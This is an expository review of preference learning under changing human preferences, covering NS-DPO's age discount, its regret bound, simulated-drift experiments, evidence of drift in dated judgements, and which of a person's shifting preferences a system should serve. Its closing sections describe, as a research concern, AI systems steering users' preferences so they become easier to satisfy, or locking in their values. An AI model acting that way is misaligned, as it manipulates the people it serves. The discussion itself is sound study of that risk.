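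The discount is too gradual to separate comparisons made before a sudden change from those made after it. Comparisons from step 80, just before the change, have a weight of 0.36, and those from step 81 have a weight of 0.38. A 20-step window would separate them perfectly, but only a developer who knew when preferences had changed could choose that length. The exponential discount at 0.95 does better than a 33-step window on both measures.

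Both schemes also discount comparisons of the same age equally, whatever their topic. A judgement about boiling eggs made six years ago is probably as good as a new one, yet it gets the same discount as a judgement of that age about travel during a pandemic.

### The regret bound

Son and colleagues prove a limit on regret, the average reward that the trained policy loses at step $T$ compared with the best policy. Up to constants and logarithms, it is

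$$d\,\sqrt{B_T}\;n^{-1/4}, \qquad \text{with } \gamma_{\text{age}} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{d\,T}},$$

for $n$ comparisons and a policy with $d$ parameters. The variation budget $B_T$ is an upper limit on the total distance the best policy's parameters move over the period. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. When preferences are fixed, the usual rate is $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as many are enough.

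The proof divides the error in the estimated parameters into a learning error, which arises because the labels are a finite random sample, and a tracking error, which arises because older labels reflect older preferences. A stronger discount increases the learning error and reduces the tracking error, and the formula for $\gamma_{\text{age}}$ balances the two.

Preferences may drift gradually or change all at once, as long as the total stays within the budget. The other assumptions are more restrictive:

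- The policy is log-linear, and its parameters and features have limited size.
- Each step's best policy corresponds to a single set of parameters.
- The reference model's responses vary in every direction of the feature space.
- Every time step has at least a fixed minimum number of comparisons and at most a fixed maximum.
- The developer knows $B_T$.

The last condition is hard to meet, since a developer who could measure the total drift would already know a good deal about current preferences. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to the amount of data and the bound stops shrinking, so collecting comparisons for longer doesn't help. The old comparisons go out of date as fast as new ones arrive.

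### Experiments with simulated drift

The first experiment matches the theory. It uses a log-linear policy with eight parameters, 16 possible responses, and 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps. The true preferences stay fixed for 33 steps, rotate gradually over the next 33, and then stay fixed again. They move by about 3.14 in total, for which the formula recommends a decay factor of about 0.94. Averaged over ten random seeds, NS-DPO's reward accuracy was above 80 per cent for every factor from 0.5 to 0.97, while DPO did worst.

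The sliding-window version reached a similar accuracy with a window of 33 steps but needed more training updates. Longer windows that included conflicting preferences did worse. Son and colleagues attribute NS-DPO's speed to its continued use of older comparisons. This can explain little of the difference in speed at a factor of 0.9, because the first 66 steps together have less than 3 per cent of the weight.

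In the other experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat with $\beta = 0.1$. GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions on world affairs, records how often people in different countries choose each answer. The researchers used American opinions for the first third of the period and German, Japanese or Brazilian opinions for the last third, with a gradual transition between them. They kept only answers whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries. NS-DPO's reward accuracy on new questions was more than 60 per cent, compared with about 55 per cent for DPO and IPO.

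Adding the time step to the prompt hardly improved DPO. In principle, a model could learn from such prompts that preferences depend on the time step, but at test time it had to answer for step 101, which it had never seen in training.

For UltraFeedback, the researchers assigned 10,000 comparisons to random time steps. One reward model, PairRM, labelled those before the change point, and another, ArmoRM, labelled the later ones and the test set. The researchers also varied the share of comparisons on which the two models disagreed. This design determines how much of the total weight is on labels that ArmoRM agrees with, in per cent:

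| Disagreement between the reward models | Change at step 51: DPO | NS-DPO | Change at step 81: DPO | NS-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 96 | 60 | 82 |
| 70% | 65 | 95 | 44 | 75 |
| 90% | 55 | 94 | 28 | 68 |
| 100% | 50 | 93 | 20 | 65 |

The results mostly follow this pattern. When the change came late and the models disagreed on most pairs, DPO learned the old preferences and NS-DPO led by up to about 20 points. Son and colleagues report that the two methods performed about equally well when the models disagreed on 70 per cent of pairs or fewer, although the calculation would predict a gap when the change came late. NS-DPO also matched DPO when preferences did not change, which suggests that the discount was harmless on 10,000 comparisons, many of which may have been redundant. Losing 61 per cent of the effective sample could do more harm on a smaller dataset.

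The last dataset consists of 15,000 comparisons from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. A helpfulness score determined the early labels and a safety score the later ones, so the simulated public stops rewarding helpful answers to dubious requests and starts rewarding safe ones. NS-DPO beat DPO and IPO at every strength of change, and its lead grew as the change moved closer to the present. But here the researchers set the decay factor from the change point $t_{\text{cp}}$, which they knew:

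$$\gamma_{\text{age}} = 1 - \frac{\log 100}{100 - t_{\text{cp}}}.$$

With natural logarithms, a change at step 81 gives a factor of 0.76, so comparisons from before the change have less than 1 per cent of the total weight. DPO did not use the time of the change, and a developer who knew it could have deleted the older data. In a version of the experiment with gradual drift, NS-DPO led DPO by more than 10 points, though its accuracy depended on the chosen factor. The printed formula for this version probably contains a misprint. It swaps the weights of the two scores, which would make preferences jump back and forth.

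All these experiments simulated the drift by relabelling the data. The time steps in the UltraFeedback and Anthropic datasets were random, so old and new comparisons covered the same kinds of prompt, and discounting the old ones did not remove any subject from training. In real data, prompts also change over time. If most comparisons about a piece of software date from the year of its release, discounting by age would weaken what the model learns about that software, even if people's preferences have not changed.

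Reward accuracy was also the only measure in the language-model experiments. It measures whether the policy ranks the currently preferred response in a pair above the other. But a policy can rank the two travel answers correctly and still write neither. Son and colleagues did not have people or a judge model compare the trained models' written answers.

### Evidence from dated judgements

Few studies measure drift in real comparisons of language-model answers. The largest, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. It included only models whose versions never changed, and visitors voted without knowing which models they were comparing. Visitors judged both answers bad in an average of 17.1 per cent of votes over the whole period, and for the same pair of models this share rose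 by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, so changes in who was voting cannot fully explain the increase.

This drift should have little effect on DPO, which learns only from decisive verdicts. In 2024, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.91 points a month, but the stronger model's share of decisive verdicts showed no trend. Raising the standard for an acceptable answer doesn't change which of two answers is better, so the loss for a recorded winner and loser stays the same.

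Developers who build comparisons from separate ratings are more exposed to changes in how strictly annotators rate. If one annotator rated an answer in 2023 and another rated an equally good one in 2024, the later answer would tend to get the lower score and become the rejected response. Chen and colleagues show that developers can estimate this drift from models that stay fixed. Subtracting the monthly changes measured on other models' pairs reduced a model's average trend from 1.40 points to 0.19. For ratings, this correction would be better than an age discount because it keeps the older data.

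The flat trend in decisive votes is an average over all subjects, so opposite changes in preferences about, say, medical advice and fiction could have cancelled out. The public log contains no prompts or answers with which to check this, and it covers only 16 months.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people over a much shorter time, up to two weeks. In three to five sessions, they asked each person which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when it involved more trade-offs. These changes include some within a single session, which can hardly be lasting drift.

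People's preferences also showed some sign of real change over time. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a rank correlation of −0.12). For the 153 people in the least consistent group, a model trained on one session made more errors the older that session was, in three of four tests. This is direct evidence that a preference model can become outdated, although the choices were hypothetical and made over a period of days.

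Keswani and colleagues argue that the right remedy depends on why people changed their answers. Reweighting by date, as in NS-DPO, is suitable when people have reconsidered their views, and methods for noisy labels are suitable when they weren't paying attention. If someone answers carelessly one time in ten throughout, discounting older answers leaves the error rate at 10 per cent and discards most of the information. But researchers can seldom tell from choices alone why an answer changed. Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, which could mean they had worked out what mattered to them or were tired.

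People may also revise their opinion of an answer once they have acted on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgements collected during a conversation can mislead when the consequences come later, and calls for collecting preference data from the same users over time. Age weighting does not solve this, because an annotator last week had no more chance to try out an answer before judging it than one in 2020.

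### Between one training run and the next

NS-DPO trains a policy to fit the preferences at step $T$, but people use the policy at later steps. Because training is offline, the policy does not change when preferences change afterwards, unless someone trains it again.

The average age of the comparisons roughly indicates how far the policy lags behind current preferences. With 100 steps of data and $\gamma_{\text{age}} = 0.95$, the weighted average age is about 19 steps, compared with about 50 in DPO. If preferences drift at a steady rate, the policy starts out roughly 19 steps behind. If the developer retrains it every 20 steps, it will be nearly 40 steps behind just before each retraining. Lowering $\gamma_{\text{age}}$ reduces the initial lag but not the lag that builds up between retrainings.

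Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study a similar lag in a mathematical model of personal assistants. Each assistant keeps an estimate $M$ of its user's values $V$ and updates it at every step:

$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,M(t) + \lambda\,V(t).$$

This estimate is a weighted average of past values, with weights that shrink by a factor of $1-\lambda$ for each step back in time, the same form as NS-DPO's discount. If the values move at a steady rate, the estimate trails them by $1/\lambda$ steps, or 20 steps at $\lambda = 0.05$. In the model, the assistant can also pull its user's values towards its estimate. If the pull is strong and the estimate updates slowly, people keep values they would otherwise have abandoned, which Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in. Their results come from equations and simulations and do not measure how strongly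 real assistants influence people.

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) examines how training on new comparisons affects preferences learned earlier, using DPO on several preference objectives in sequence. Earlier preferences partly deteriorated, stayed stable or improved, depending on how the objectives were related, how strong their signals were and in what order they came. Directly opposed gradients did not appear to be the main cause of the deterioration.

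Much of the other work on repeated preference training tries to prevent forgetting. *LifeAlign* (2025) trains on a sequence drawn from six datasets and measures how well the model retains what it learned earlier. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes the general approach as a loss on current preferences plus a penalty for departing from earlier policies. The penalty makes sense if the new data add a subject and the earlier preferences still hold. When preferences have reversed, it preserves outdated behaviour, and a measure of retention counts a successful update as a failure. NS-DPO has the opposite bias because it discounts older comparisons whether or not they are still valid.

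Recommender systems receive new feedback continuously, so their developers have had to deal with change sooner. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the video platform Kuaishou that learns from a one-click question about whether the viewer is satisfied. About 0.5 per cent of video views trigger the question and viewers answer under 2 per cent of those, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. The developers consider DPO's fixed reference model unsuitable for a system that updates continuously. They replace it with a part of the network that trains on the questionnaire answers and updates alongside the main model.

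Meta's system, described in *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), stores changing preferences outside the model's parameters, in a written profile of each user's interests. Users can change the profile by text, voice or button, and a language model reads it each time it ranks posts. DPO is used only to train the model to judge how well posts match the profile, so someone who asks for fewer political videos can see a difference without any retraining. This resembles the date-in-the-prompt baseline, but the prompt contains the preference itself, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a date. The approach works for preferences that users can put into words, but is less suited to a gradual shift in what a whole population regards as a good answer.

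### Whose preferences, and at what time

An age discount assumes that the latest preferences are the right target. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both requests are sincere, but they contradict each other. Carroll and colleagues ask which of a person's preferences, or which combination of them, a system should serve when those preferences change.

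The problem is harder if the system can influence those preferences. A system that maximises satisfaction over a long period may find it easier to change what people want than to give them what they want now. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers:

| Target | Judgement that counts | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's own at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
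| Final | The person's own at the end | Gives even freer rein to influence |
| Initial | The person's own at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | What the person would have thought without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | The person's own at each moment, if the system leaves its natural course unchanged | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
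| Myopic | The person's own about the next step only | Less capable, and can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged | A single set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every set the person might come to hold | Sometimes only doing nothing qualifies |

They find that each target either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful, and suspect that no definitive answer exists. Son and colleagues place NS-DPO between two of these targets. It favours present preferences during training, and later users then get a model that serves the initial preferences.

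In NS-DPO, an old comparison counts only as evidence about current preferences. A developer could find the value of $\gamma_{\text{age}}$ that best predicts Alice's choices this week and still not know whether her earlier request should bind her. The decay factor therefore differs from a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, cited by Tomašev and colleagues, in which a rational choice weighs the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves.

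Repeated retraining can make the influence problem worse. Once people have used a model for a while, their new comparisons partly reflect expectations they formed by using it. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not break this lock-in, because people may sincerely confirm the preferences the system gave them. An age discount also reduces the weight of the older judgements that could reveal the change. Suppose a developer has 100 steps of comparisons from before a model's release and collects another 45 afterwards at the same rate. With equal weights, the earlier judgements make up 69 per cent of the total weight, but at $\gamma_{\text{age}} = 0.95$ they make up only 10 per cent.
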